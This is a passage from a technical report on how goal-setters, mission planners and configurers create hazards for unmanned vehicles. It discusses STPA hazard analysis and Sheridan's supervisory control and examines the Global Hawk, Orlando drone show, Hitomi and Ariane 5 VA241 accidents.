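# Hazards from the people who plan, configure and set goals for unmanned systems

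## Who decides what an unmanned vehicle will do

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle that travels with nobody on board. Usually an onboard computer steers it while a person, called the operator, supervises from elsewhere over a radio link. Most people think of the operator as the one in charge, but the operator usually takes over a vehicle that already has a destination, a route, a set of limits and stored instructions for emergencies. Other people may have chosen all of these days or months earlier. Their choices can injure someone, wreck the vehicle or waste the mission, and several accidents have begun with such choices. Engineers who look for these outcomes in advance, a practice called hazard analysis, therefore have to decide what to do about people who are absent when the vehicle moves.

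### One flight, from request to landing

Suppose that after a storm, the property manager of a warehouse asks for drone photographs of the whole roof by Friday and says the drone must keep away from the school next door. The manager has set a goal, a deadline and a constraint before anyone has handled the drone.

A planner draws the route in software as a string of points, each with a height and a speed. The same person may write the contingency plan, the commands stored in advance for an abnormal event. SPH Engineering's *Failsafe settings*, a manual page for the route-planning software UgCS, lists the choices for some drones. If satellite positioning drops out, the drone can wait or land. If the battery runs low, it can go home or continue the route. Both menus also have a "do not modify" option, which keeps the drone's existing setting. A planner who picks it leaves the decision to whoever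 chose that setting, perhaps without knowing what it is.

Those settings came from whoever prepared the drone, possibly on the day the company bought it. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, from the manual of an open-source autopilot (the software that flies the vehicle), shows how much there is to set. Someone has to choose what the vehicle does when the radio link drops, at which battery levels it warns, turns back or lands, and how far and how high it may go from its launch point. The distance and height limits form a simple geofence, a stored boundary meant to contain the vehicle, although PX4's ordinary geofence response starts only after the vehicle has crossed it.

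Settings also control how a drone returns home. On another autopilot, according to ArduPilot's *RTL Mode* (short for "return to launch"), a returning drone climbs to a stored height, 15 metres by default, and flies straight back. Unless the settings are changed, that path can cross a geofenced area, such as the one around the school. A height limit, if switched on, also caps the climb. Suppose one employee raises the return height to 40 metres to clear a 30-metre chimney, and another later sets a height limit of 25 metres to keep the drone low. The drone would then fly home below the top of the chimney, even though each setting looks sensible by itself.

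The operator checks the drone, launches it and watches it fly. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that Part 107, the US rules for small commercial drones, requires the pilot or a chain of observers to keep the aircraft in sight unless the regulator grants a waiver. The remote pilot in command is responsible for compliance, according to National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights*. Part 108, a proposed rule for longer flights, would put more of that responsibility on the organisation, but it was still under federal review when Ryan wrote *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

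Despite this responsibility, the operator has few decisions left to make, and most are about whether to interrupt the vehicle. When an emergency response triggers on PX4, the vehicle by default holds its position for a few seconds to give the operator time to notice and override the response, usually by switching flight mode. Moving the sticks during the pause does not override it. The length of the pause is also a parameter, and it can be set to zero, so the person who sets it decides how long the operator has to override the response.

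### Roles, not job titles

The flight involved four kinds of decision, and this report names people by the kind they are making. The *goal-setter* decides what the vehicle is to achieve, with what priorities and constraints. The *mission planner* writes the route, the tasks and the contingency plans. The *configurer* sets parameters, limits, maps or software options before or between runs. The *operator* controls or supervises the vehicle while it runs. The firm that runs the drone is often called the "operator" too, but this report calls it the *operating company*. Goal-setters, planners and configurers are *non-operators*, because they shape the vehicle's behaviour without controlling or supervising it during the run.

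A freelance roof inspector may set the goals, plan the flight, configure the drone and operate it, all in one morning. *A Collaborative Approach for Surface Inspection Using Aerial Robots and Computer Vision* describes an operator who tells a flying robot which area to cover and which exploration strategy to use, then observes it at work. That person does some goal-setting and planning before operating. A pilot can also operate first and configure afterwards, for example by changing the return height after landing and then handing the drone to a colleague for the next flight.

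Who holds which role matters less when one person holds them all, as the freelancer does, because that person at least had the chance to know every setting. But even the freelancer chose the return height before seeing the situation in which the drone would use it, and may have forgotten the number by then.

### Sheridan's five functions

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an account of this kind of work, called *supervisory control*. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, in which a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed action. In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes a control loop by itself, repeatedly sensing and acting, as when a drone holds its height in a gusty wind. The person only sets up the computer, adjusts it occasionally and receives information from it.

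Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, divided the supervisor's work into five functions:

1. Planning is deciding what to instruct the computer to do.
2. Instructing is programming those plans into it.
3. Monitoring is watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments.
4. Intervening is breaking into the automatic control, to stop one task and start another or to deal with an emergency.
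5. Learning is drawing from experience whatever will improve the next plan.

The list has changed a little over the years. A version on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) website has six functions, with diagnosis of problems before intervention. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, reproduce Sheridan's wording in a version where "teaching" replaces "instructing", planning is done "off-line" and monitoring "online".

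Planning and teaching, the first two functions in Sheridan's cycle of supervisor behaviour, don't require the vehicle to be running or the person to be near it. They produce a file, which one person can write in March and another can load in June. Monitoring and intervening have to happen while the vehicle runs. An operating company can therefore split the cycle after teaching and give the two parts to different people.

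Splitting the work between a planner and an operator makes it harder for the planner to learn from what happens. In the 1984 account, information returns almost at once within monitoring, more slowly from intervening to instructing, and at long intervals from learning to planning. Someone who does the whole job remembers the lesson when making the next plan. When the work is split, the operator sees the drone pass uncomfortably close to the chimney, and the planner finds out only if the operator reports it.

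For Sheridan and Hennessy, "planning" includes setting subgoals under task goals that somebody has already given. They describe a system in which goals pass down from level to level, resources and limitations come up from below, and the reasons for any decision lie one level above it. An operator who has received only a route may not know whether the property manager cared more about complete photographs or about the school, and may guess wrong when it is impossible to satisfy both.

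### What sets planners, configurers and goal-setters apart

The people who plan, configure and set goals for an unmanned vehicle have to predict the conditions it will meet. A planner working on Wednesday cannot see a crane that a builder will put up on Thursday night, and a configurer who chose a drone's return height at purchase did not know which roofs it would fly to. But all of these people have more time than the operator, and can look up a value, ask a colleague or run a simulation without the battery draining.

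One decision by the people who plan, configure or set goals for unmanned vehicles can affect many flights. An operator's slip spoils one flight, but a wrong number in a settings file copied to forty drones is present on every flight of all forty until somebody notices. Sheridan and Hennessy conjectured that losing control through an inappropriate action becomes more likely as the span of control, the delay and the reach of the action's effects increase, unless subordinates exercise local control by interpreting the general command. They had no data for this, but the exception seems right and important. Here the operator is the subordinate, who might adapt a fleet-wide setting to a particular roof if the operator can see and change it.

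Operators quite often can't tell how a vehicle has been configured. PX4 has a function that turns the vehicle back when the battery has only enough flying time left to get home. If nobody has entered the battery's capacity and the battery does not supply its own estimate, the function never triggers, and the operator is not warned. A cruder protection, based on the percentage of charge left, still works. PX4 also does not recheck an uploaded mission when someone changes the geofence parameters, even in mid-flight. It rechecks the mission only when someone next activates mission mode or uploads a mission or geofence plan. Sheridan and Hennessy had noticed this general pattern decades earlier. Layered systems tend to hide activity at other levels, which is efficient in normal operation but makes the system's configuration very hard to work out in abnormal conditions.

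Decisions can also be hard to undo. Some stored responses are final, such as flight termination, which turns off all the controllers. A plan for a lost link takes effect just when the operator may have no way to send a correction. The planner or configurer who wrote it is then the last person to influence what the vehicle does. That person has often gone home and gets no feedback during the run, though a planner may also stand next to the operator and watch the same screen. These features vary in degree, and a company can change them by changing where people work.

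### Hazard analysis and the four steps of STPA

The older methods of hazard analysis mostly identify things that break or deviate. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from the accident and work back through the combinations of events that would produce it. In a hazard and operability study, they look for departures from intended behaviour. These methods suit machinery whose parts wear out at measurable rates.

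Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that it suits software and people much less well, because neither fails at random in the way the arithmetic requires, and because a loss can occur when every part has worked. In one of their examples, from the car ferries in Washington state, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the parked cars as designed. No part of any car had failed, but the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. Similarly, a drone can hit a chimney without any part failing if it is flying at exactly the height someone stored in it.

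Their alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which treats safety as a problem of control, meaning who or what gives commands, based on what beliefs, and with what feedback. They report that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and more. This is a strong claim, and it comes from two proponents of the method who cite workshop presentations for the details. STPA has four steps, which they illustrate with a small example, an airliner's autobrake, which slows the aircraft automatically after landing.

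The analysts begin with *losses*, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, such as injury or a damaged aircraft. From these they derive *hazards*, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. One hazard is that the aircraft slows too little after landing. This might do no harm on a long, empty runway, but it counts as a hazard because the designers have some control over the braking and cannot control what stands at the far end. The analysts then turn the hazard into a constraint, that the aircraft must slow at a certain rate within a certain time of touchdown.

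Next they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what commands what, and what feedback each receives. The flight crew is at the top, the brake control unit below it and the wheel brakes at the bottom. The crew arms and sets the unit, the unit sends braking commands, and wheel speeds and fault indications travel upwards. The crew and the unit are both *controllers*, and each has a *process model*, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls and the surroundings. (For the unit, these are stored values, such as whether the aircraft has landed.) An arrow means only that someone can give a command, and the recipient may not obey it. The diagram can also extend above the crew. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, draws operations management above the human operator, with procedures going down and reports coming up, and the 2018 handbook counts priority-setting by managers as a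 form of control.

In the third step the analysts look for *unsafe control actions*, commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four ways for this to happen:

| Way of being unsafe | Autobrake example |
|---|---|
| The controller omits the command | No braking after landing, although the crew armed the system |
| The controller gives the command | Braking during a normal takeoff |
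| The timing or order is wrong | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | Braking ends before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed |

Whether a command is dangerous depends mostly on its context. Braking is fine in itself, for example, but dangerous during takeoff. If a command includes a number, the analysts also ask whether it could be too large or too small, so braking too weakly after landing goes into the second row. They keep an entry on the list even when a safeguard exists, so the automatic braking unit's entries stay even though the crew can brake by hand. STPA is a worst-case method, and this step does not estimate how likely any entry is.

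The *loss scenarios* come last and describe what can lead to an unsafe control action or a hazard. For example, an armed autobrake might not brake on a wet runway because the wheels slide over the water without spinning fast enough, so the unit's process model still treats the aircraft as airborne. Or the unit might send the right command, but a failed actuator never applies the brakes. The older methods also find this kind of cause.

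In another scenario from Leveson and Thomas, a fault indication for the brake unit comes on in the cockpit, and the crew leaves the unit powered because the operating procedures did not tell them to switch it off. To prevent this, somebody has to change the procedures, and the person who wrote them was probably nowhere near the aircraft. An analyst can stop at the crew or treat the procedure writer as a controller too, with their own beliefs and feedback. Later extensions of STPA give more detailed guidance on why human controllers act as they do.

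## Accidents that began in planning or configuration

Investigators have traced several accidents to people who, like the procedure writer, had finished their work before the vehicle moved. Good accounts of such cases are scarce. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, gathered US military records for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but much of what he received was short summaries, some only one sentence long. The five cases below are better documented. Two involve unmanned space vehicles, and official inquiries explained how a wrong number got on board.

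### The Global Hawk taxi accident of December 1999

The Global Hawk is a jet-powered surveillance drone that flies for a day or more at around 60,000 feet (18 kilometres). In 1999 the US Air Force was still testing it, mostly from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Congress required an outside study of the programme, so Drezner and Leonard (2002) examined the tests for RAND, a research organisation, in *Innovative Development*. The designers meant the aircraft to be fully autonomous, and one operator compared it to a "wind-up toy". Planners wrote out the taxi before take-off, the flight, the landing and the taxi back in advance, along with contingency plans for returning early, and the aircraft followed these plans.

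On 6 December 1999 the third Global Hawk developed a temperature problem in its electronics bay, and the team called it back. The early return put the aircraft onto its contingency plans, and because Edwards was busy with other traffic, it had to use a secondary plan for landing and taxiing. The landing went well. According to Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says*, the aircraft had come to a full stop when it received a mistaken command to taxi at 155 knots (287 km/h). It sped up, failed to make a turn, ran off the runway and ended with its nose in the desert sand. The damage cost about $5.3 million.

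Williams (2006), who had obtained the investigation board's complete report, explains in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* how the taxi speed was set. The planning software filled in the speed between waypoints, the stored points along the route. Whenever two consecutive waypoints differed in height by more than a set amount, the software entered 155 knots, the aircraft's descent speed. This makes sense in the air, where a large drop in height between waypoints means the aircraft is descending. The developers had not expected consecutive waypoints on the ground to differ by that much, but two on this taxi route did, so the software applied the rule as written and entered 155 knots.

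The crew did not know that the plan contained the number, and so had no reason to hold back the command to start taxiing.

Drezner and Leonard describe the fault a little differently, as instructions to accelerate and turn right as the aircraft would after takeoff. Williams writes that the aircraft landed at an alternate airport, not at Edwards as in the other accounts. Neither difference matters much here, because in every account the bad command was already in the stored plan when the aircraft took off. Nobody had checked that the taxi commands for that contingency would make the aircraft do what the planners intended.

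Anyone who read that line would surely have noticed a taxi speed of 155 knots, but each plan had hundreds of waypoints and took weeks or months to prepare. The Air Force's general planning system, which the Global Hawk's own software had to work with, was not built for such long missions. The programme had also shortened the demonstration phase while still pushing for the required number of flights. As a result, Drezner and Leonard found, the test staff were working on five or more mission plans at once. The contractor's people in San Diego and the Air Force's programme office in Dayton both knew that the work exceeded the resources. An Air Force test squadron, which at times supplied half of the planning capacity, said afterwards that it had expected planning to break down.

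Part of the cause was an earlier decision about money. When the contractors bid for the engineering phase, they knew that a planning system fit for sustained operations would cost much more, and the programme chose not to pay for one. The decision was reasonable given the programme's aim, which was to demonstrate that the aircraft was useful to the military. Nobody had defined "useful" to include preparing flights quickly. But the decision left the planners with slow tools when the programme later asked them to work fast. The people who set these goals did not work on the taxi plan, though they greatly influenced how carefully anyone could check it.

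The first reports gave a simpler cause. Liang (2000), a news item in *Air Force* from the week the board published its findings, attributed the accident to a "software glitch", whereas Drezner and Leonard call it a "mission planning failure". Both labels can fit. The software did not malfunction, but it followed a rule that its designers had not thought through, which could be called a glitch, and the planning process then failed to catch the result. But the labels suggest different repairs. Correcting the rule would stop the software from treating a sloping taxiway as a descent. Validating every contingency plan could also catch an absurd speed that had another cause, such as a typing error. Drezner and Leonard's label therefore seems more useful.

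The Air Force changed how it validated mission plans and stopped all Global Hawk test flights until March 2000. In February, the Air Force Flight Test Center at Edwards took over responsibility for the testing from the contractor, Teledyne Ryan. Participants disagreed about whether this arrangement would have prevented the accident. Some thought the Center would have moved more slowly and followed a more structured process. The military command that was trying the aircraft out in exercises complained of more bureaucracy and rules, by which it may well have meant the same slower, more structured process.

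### The Orlando drone show of December 2024

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements was due to fly 500 small drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Each drone weighed about a kilogram and followed its own stored path to form animated pictures with the others. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, relies on the remote pilot in command and the company for much of the sequence of events.

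The pilot reported a standard set-up. The crew did the preflight checks, made sure all the show computers had the same up-to-date programming, and laid the drones out in a grid on a small peninsula. About five drones did not accept the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi access points, and about five minutes before showtime all 500 drones were on the network. The crew then restarted the fleet to bring it into "show ready" mode. Two drones still had problems, so the crew removed them. Everything else showed green, and the countdown began.

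At a holiday show in Florida, watched by thousands of people, the drones failed to lift off in even layers as planned. Nobody had sent them the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths. As they moved towards their first picture, they shifted position and height, and some collided. Many fell, and video shows one streaking towards the audience. A drone hit a boy in the face and chest. ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida* reported that he was seven and needed surgery.

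The green indications evidently did not confirm that a drone had the right flight paths. The programming check, at least as the pilot described it, had a similar gap. It compared the show computers with one another, so it would not have shown that they had yet to send the missing file to the drones.

The company found two further errors when it reviewed the drones' logs and settings. The whole show was rotated by 7°, and the geofence was set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre. According to the NTSB, the rotation brought the hard geofence too close to the audience, and the two errors together left a smaller safety area than the company's standards required.

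Even a small rotation can move a point a long way if the point is far from the centre. A rotation of angle θ moves a point at distance *r* from the centre by a straight-line distance of 2*r* sin(θ/2). At 7°, a point 100 metres from the centre moves 12.2 metres, and a point 200 metres away moves about 24 metres.

Only part of this movement is towards the audience. The NTSB gives no distances, so suppose that one side of the fence is 120 metres long and runs parallel to the front row, 80 metres from the centre of the show. Each end of that side is then 100 metres from the centre. The rotation moves one end 12.2 metres, which brings it 6.7 metres closer to the audience, and moves the other end away. A drone at the nearer end is therefore much closer to people than planned, while someone standing in the middle would notice almost nothing. If the 5-metre setting also let the drones stray 4 metres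 further than usual, the margin at the nearer end would shrink by nearly 11 metres.

The missing file seems to have caused the drones to collide, while the rotation and the fence setting affected how close to the crowd they could collide. This is an inference from the sequence of events, since the NTSB has not said how much each error contributed. It also has not said who failed to send the file, who aligned the show or who set the fence. One person or several may have made these errors, possibly including the pilot. The NTSB does not appear to have published a final report.

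Once the drones were falling, the pilot had to decide whether to stop the show. After considering the steps needed to pause it, the difficulty of recovering drones already in the air, and their planned paths, the pilot judged it safest for the audience to let the rest continue. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further trouble. This doesn't prove the decision was right, but it does show that an abort command may be of little use when hundreds of vehicles are flying close together. It would have been better to intervene before liftoff, but the crew saw green status indications then.

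Sky Elements has proposed to the FAA that crews get more time on site before a show, that pilots get more training, and that the chief pilot or a second in command be on call to verify that the crew has completed every step. The on-call check would add someone who is not under the same time pressure as the crew, but how much it helps will depend on what that person can see. A chief pilot who looked at the fence value and the alignment might have caught both errors, but one who only asked by phone whether the checks were done would probably have been told they were.

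### The termination command of March 1999

On 29 March 1999, eight months before the taxi accident, officials at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada destroyed another Global Hawk, which was flying over a naval weapons station at China Lake, within the area that Edwards was responsible for. They were preparing for the Global Hawk's first demonstration exercise and tested the flight termination code, a radio command that makes the aircraft crash, without knowing that one was in the air.

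When it received the command, the aircraft shut down its engine, erased its classified data, set its flaps for a spiral, rolled onto its back and dived into the desert, according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*. Baker (1999), in *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards*, reported the next day that the flight had lasted about 20 minutes and that nobody was hurt. The aircraft and its sensors had cost about $45 million.

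The officials at Nellis broke no rule by failing to coordinate their signal with Edwards. Flight International explains that the Air Force required people to coordinate radio frequencies only within a single training area, and Edwards and Nellis belonged to different ones. This is sensible for aircraft at ordinary heights, but these commands travel in a straight line, so the higher an aircraft flies, the more distant the transmitters that can reach it. The horizon is about 195 kilometres away from an aircraft at 3 kilometres, and about 480 kilometres away at the Global Hawk's cruising height. Whoever wrote the rule presumably did not consider aircraft that fly so high.

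Ryan had aborted the same flight on the Friday and decided to repeat it on the Monday. The incident report faulted Ryan for not following the notification procedures for the revised mission, but some participants told Drezner and Leonard that Ryan had informed the right office at Edwards, and that the person who normally coordinated frequencies was on leave that day. Even if Ryan did everything correctly, the news might not have reached Nellis, because the rule did not require Edwards to pass it on.

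Nobody on the ground could override the command. Afterwards the Air Force changed its frequency procedures and modified how the Global Hawk's flight termination worked.

### Hitomi's thruster settings

JAXA, the Japanese space agency, launched the X-ray satellite Hitomi on 17 February 2016 and lost it on 26 March. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) traces the events from one wrong keyboard entry to the satellite's break-up.

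After reaching orbit, the satellite extended a long boom with an instrument at the end. This changed its balance, so the ground team had to replace some of its control parameters. On 25 February, JAXA and the company that supported its operations decided to recalculate the thruster settings too, using the thrusters' actual properties. The documents written before launch did not mention this recalculation. JAXA and the company also did not share which values would change and how.

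An operator at the company, acting as a configurer, produced a table of numbers with one software tool and entered it into a second. The second tool required negative numbers to be entered as positive ones. The operator had experience with both tools but was doing this job for the first time and did not know about the conversion. Developers had built the tools for their own testing, so there was no manual or operational training.

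JAXA gives a simplified example of what the wrong signs did. To turn the satellite one way about an axis, the software should fire the second and fourth of four thrusters, with firing times of 0, 100, 0 and 100. With the signs wrong, it calculated 0, −100, 0 and −100. A later step saves fuel by subtracting the smallest of the four values from all of them. Subtracting −100 added 100 to each value, giving 100, 0, 100 and 0. This fired the first and third thrusters, which turn the satellite the opposite way, so a command to slow a spin could speed it up.

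A simulation could have revealed the problem before anyone sent the values. The operator asked a colleague in conversation to run one, but did not make clear that the new thruster parameters needed verifying, and nobody verified them. The company was busy that day, partly because of this unplanned job. JAXA ordered the change without confirming the preparations and did not notice that the verification was missing. Neither organisation had defined how to confirm that a verification had been done before the next step. On 28 February an operator transmitted the parameters on JAXA's instruction.

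They did no harm for 27 days, because the satellite normally turned itself with spinning wheels. On 26 March a separate problem brought the thrusters into use. After a planned turn, the attitude software calculated that the satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour when it was still. The wheels turned to counter this rotation, which set the satellite spinning. Momentum built up in the wheels, and when they neared their limit, according to JAXA's reconstruction, the satellite switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters. The thrusters spun it increasingly fast until the solar panels and the boom broke off.

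The operators had little chance to step in. The main control station could contact the satellite only five times a day, and the team had started the turn at the end of one of those contacts. Stations in Spain and Australia picked up abnormal readings three times that morning, but nobody assessed what was wrong with the satellite's attitude.

JAXA also traced the loss to the project's priorities. The project had detailed requirements for good observing conditions and few for safety. To avoid interrupting observations, it had asked for a design that did not use the sun sensor to check whether the satellite was pointing the wrong way. That sensor might have revealed the false rotation in time. The thruster settings were therefore one of several causes, although according to JAXA they turned a slow drift into a destructive spin.

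JAXA responded with a rule that teams should generally send a spacecraft only parameter values verified before launch, and should first test any others on a simulator or something comparable. It also decided that the project manager and the lead scientist must be different people, because on Hitomi one person had been responsible for both the satellite's safety and its scientific results.

### The wrong angle on Ariane 5 flight VA241

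On 25 January 2018 an Ariane 5 rocket left French Guiana with two communications satellites and flew in the wrong direction from the first seconds. Arianespace (2018), which ran the launch, and the European Space Agency (ESA) published the conclusions of an independent inquiry.

A rocket tracks its heading with inertial units, which measure its motion from a known starting direction. People must supply that direction before launch, as an angle from north. ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) describes a mission that needed an angle of 70° instead of the 90° usual for flights to its kind of orbit. The specification gave 90°, and the rocket flew 20° too far south.

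Seradata, a company that keeps a database of space launches, explains in *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018) that the exception was needed because one of the satellites had to leave the rocket at a right angle to the direction of travel. With the usual alignment, this manoeuvre would have taken one of the rocket's gyroscopes past its null position. The wrong value looked familiar because it was the usual one, and Seradata attributes the failure of the standard quality checks to the rarity of this change.

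Comparing the rocket with its specification also could not have revealed the error, because the error was in the specification itself. The team also tested each flight on a simulator, but ESA acknowledged that this test left out a few parameters because of their nature. To catch the error, someone would have had to check the figure of 90 against the mission's requirements.

People on the ground could see on the track display that the rocket was veering south, but they could not steer it back. The tracking stations further along the route were pointing at the planned path, and they lost the rocket's signal after 9 minutes and 26 seconds. For most of the flight, nobody knew where it was. Seradata reported local concern that the rocket had passed close to the town of Kourou and that nobody had tried to destroy it. Both satellites survived, but their orbit was tilted by about 20° instead of the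 planned 3°, and they set off for their intended positions using their own propulsion.

After the inquiry, Arianespace and the rocket's manufacturer tightened the process for writing and verifying launch documents and added consistency checks. They did not need to change the rocket, because the launcher and its flight program had worked perfectly.

### Causal patterns that recur

These cases cannot show how often planning errors cause accidents, because this section includes only accidents that began with such errors. The cases involve systems as different as a drone show and a rocket launch, but they are more alike than one would expect, and six patterns come up repeatedly.

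1. The error was often in a safeguard. The taxi command belonged to a contingency plan, the wrong signs mattered only in Hitomi's safe mode, the Orlando geofence was there to protect the crowd, and the termination system existed to end a dangerous flight. Teams seldom use these functions, so months of normal operation may reveal nothing about whether the stored values are right.

2. Somebody was doing an unusual job with familiar tools. Hitomi's configurer had used the software before, though never for this task. VA241 needed an exception to a value that was correct on most flights. The wrong number could look quite normal as a result. Ninety degrees was the standard alignment, and 155 knots was a good speed for a descent.

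3. A check existed, but it did not cover the item that was wrong. The Ariane simulation left out certain parameters, the frequency rule stopped at the edge of a training area, and validation had not reached the secondary contingency plan. With Hitomi the right check was available, and two organisations went ahead without making sure that anyone had run it.

4. The operator could not see the error or could not safely undo it. Williams describes a similar accident with the Hunter, a US Army drone. A maintenance worker switched off its autopilot and forgot to switch it back on. The pilot who took off did not use the autopilot and so noticed nothing, and the pilot who took over in flight relied on it and crashed. What an operator can do may also depend on earlier planning. In a report on a later Global Hawk crash, Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that planners code the waypoints weeks before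 a flight, including the diversion points that a pilot can select by hand.

5. People were short of time, usually because of decisions made elsewhere. This holds for the Global Hawk planners, for Hitomi's support company and for the Orlando crew in the last minutes before the show. The published conclusions on VA241 contain no sign of it, so a rushed team is not a necessary ingredient.

6. The equipment mostly did what people had told it to do. An engineer looking for parts that might break would have found little to worry about in either Global Hawk accident or in VA241. Orlando and Hitomi are less clear-cut. A few drones had refused their launch data, which took up the crew's attention shortly before the show, and Hitomi's star tracker had misbehaved before the thrusters ever fired.

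The organisations responded mainly to the third pattern, with stricter checks and procedures. The Air Force and JAXA also reassigned responsibilities, and Sky Elements asked for more time on site, which would reduce the hurry. But changing who checks a plan does not give its author better information. A manual would have helped the person who configured Hitomi more than closer supervision.

How an analyst explains one of these accidents depends on whose decision they examine. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, separates cases where a controller had adequate information and still gave an unsafe command from cases where the information was inadequate, and treats safe commands that go wrong after they are given as a further problem. The computer on board the Ariane rocket had inadequate information because it had received the wrong starting angle. Whoever wrote 90 in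 the specification may have had the mission's requirements available, or may not have been told that this flight was an exception. An analyst who examines only the rocket cannot tell which of these happened, and the two call for different remedies.

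## The case for analysing the vehicle with one responsible operator

Every analyst has to stop tracing causes at some point. The wrong angle in the Ariane specification can be traced to the person who wrote it, and then to a manager, a customer and a budget. An analyst who tries to follow all of them may never finish, which is one reason to stop at the vehicle and the person operating it.

In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* (2009), Alexander, Herbert and Kelly argued for analysing the vehicle and one responsible operator together as the system. They came from the University of York and the defence company BAE Systems, and were trying to derive safety requirements for machines that act largely by themselves. To do that, they needed to know which people belonged inside the system and which in its surroundings.

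### The Combined Autonomous System

In practice, they draw the boundary around the vehicle, its control interface and one responsible operator, a unit they call the *Combined Autonomous System*. The analyst then works through the scenarios that the designers expect. For the roof drone, one scenario might be losing the radio link while photographing the warehouse in a gusty wind, with children in the school playground. The analyst has to examine in detail only how the parts inside the boundary must respond to each scenario, so the property manager and the person who chose the return height get less attention.

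Analysing the vehicle with one responsible operator keeps the work small enough for a small team to manage. It also lets the team compare an unmanned vehicle with a crewed one, because the two look the same from outside. A helicopter crew photographing a roof must stay clear of a nearby school and chimney, and so must a drone with its operator. The safety requirements can therefore stay the same, and the designers decide separately how much of the job to give to the computer.

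Another argument for this boundary, which Alexander and colleagues do not make, is that a planner's mistake cannot hurt anyone until the vehicle acts on it. If engineers build in a maximum taxi speed, the aircraft will not taxi at 155 knots no matter who entered the number or why, and the analyst does not need to know anything about the planner. This works well when one limit is right for every mission. A fixed limit would not have helped the Ariane rocket, because 90° was the correct angle on most flights and so could not be excluded.

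### The remote pilot in command

US law fits this boundary well. Section 107.19 of Part 107 makes the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and the final authority over it. Other sections require that pilot, before the flight, to assess the weather, the airspace and the people and property nearby, brief everyone directly taking part, make sure that the control links work and the battery has enough charge, and check that the drone is in a condition for safe operation.

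These sections do not mention stored settings such as the return height. But a pilot could hardly call a drone safe to fly if it would hit a chimney on its way back, so in practice the pilot answers for a setting that a configurer may have chosen. This helps because somebody on site has a reason to check the settings, and a regulator knows whom to ask about the flight. The single-operator analysis would fit the proposed Part 108 less well, because that rule would move more responsibility to the organisation.

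However, the pilot's legal responsibility does not make a hidden setting, such as a missing battery capacity, any easier to see. An analyst who assumes that the pilot checks everything because the law says so is relying on a check the pilot has no good way to perform.

Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is appealing partly because it is convenient. Civil aviation and most armed forces assume that in any situation one person is in charge and is responsible by default for what happens, so an analysis built on the same assumption is easier to present to them.

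### The authors' own reservations

The authors rate the Combined Autonomous System as only "adequate" and prefer a model of the whole system, of the kind promoted by Nancy Leveson. In such a model, people and machines are both parts with responsibilities, capabilities and constraints, so the awkward question of where to put the humans becomes many smaller questions. In 2009 it was hard to recommend this to a working engineer, because no textbook took a beginner through it and Leveson's own book was unfinished. This is less of a problem now that the 2018 STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas provides roughly that kind of guide. But modelling a whole system still requires knowledge of several fields, a combination few engineers have.

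They also warn that analysing the vehicle with a single operator leads analysts towards "one operator, one site of blame". Analysts may also be tempted to rely on the operator to prevent every hazard, a job people do poorly. Operators in nuclear and chemical plants struggle to stay alert through long quiet periods, then have to step in suddenly without the understanding or practice they need. The supervisor of a highly automated drone is in much the same position, whereas an airline pilot or air traffic controller stays busy and keeps in practice.

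The paper's seven human roles go well beyond supervision. A person may act as a safety function, ready to intervene, or may do a task that the machine cannot do. A person may also supply general intelligence, because even following a written procedure takes judgement. A mediator explains the vehicle's state to others and passes their wishes back to it. Maintainers look after the machine. Peers share its roads or airspace and need to predict what it will do, so some behaviour that would be harmless on an empty road may have to be forbidden. Rescuers fetch the vehicle when it gets stuck, and a British Army officer died in Afghanistan while trying to recover a drone.

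Planners, configurers and goal-setters are missing from the list. The paper says that it covers the most salient roles, so the list is not meant to be complete, but it also says that ignoring any one of the seven would leave some risk unaddressed. The same surely applies to the missing roles. The paper comes close to mentioning them twice. It says that advanced planning and learning algorithms need "extensive configuration" before anyone can use them for a given task, but only as evidence that such algorithms lack general intelligence. It also gives "Go Scud hunting", an order to find and attack missile launchers, as an example of a very general instruction, but no role on the list covers the person who gives that order.

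A deeper problem with the comparison to crewed vehicles is that somebody has to make in advance, for an unmanned aircraft, many of the decisions that the crew of an ordinary aircraft make in flight. According to an Air Force investigation board that Williams quotes, planning for the Global Hawk covered everything that the pilot and crew of a manned aircraft would do for the mission, and began up to 270 days before the flight.

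The pilot makes those decisions on a crewed aircraft, but planners outside the boundary make them for the Global Hawk. A boundary around the vehicle and its operator therefore includes much less of the decision-making for the unmanned system, though the two systems may look superficially similar. This seems a more serious objection than the gaps in the list of roles, because it undermines one of the main reasons for choosing the boundary.

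### Counts of military accidents

The objection would matter less in practice if operators accounted for nearly all the accidents people contributed to. Three reviews of US military records give a rough idea of that share, but their figures are not independent because they cover the same services and many of the same years.

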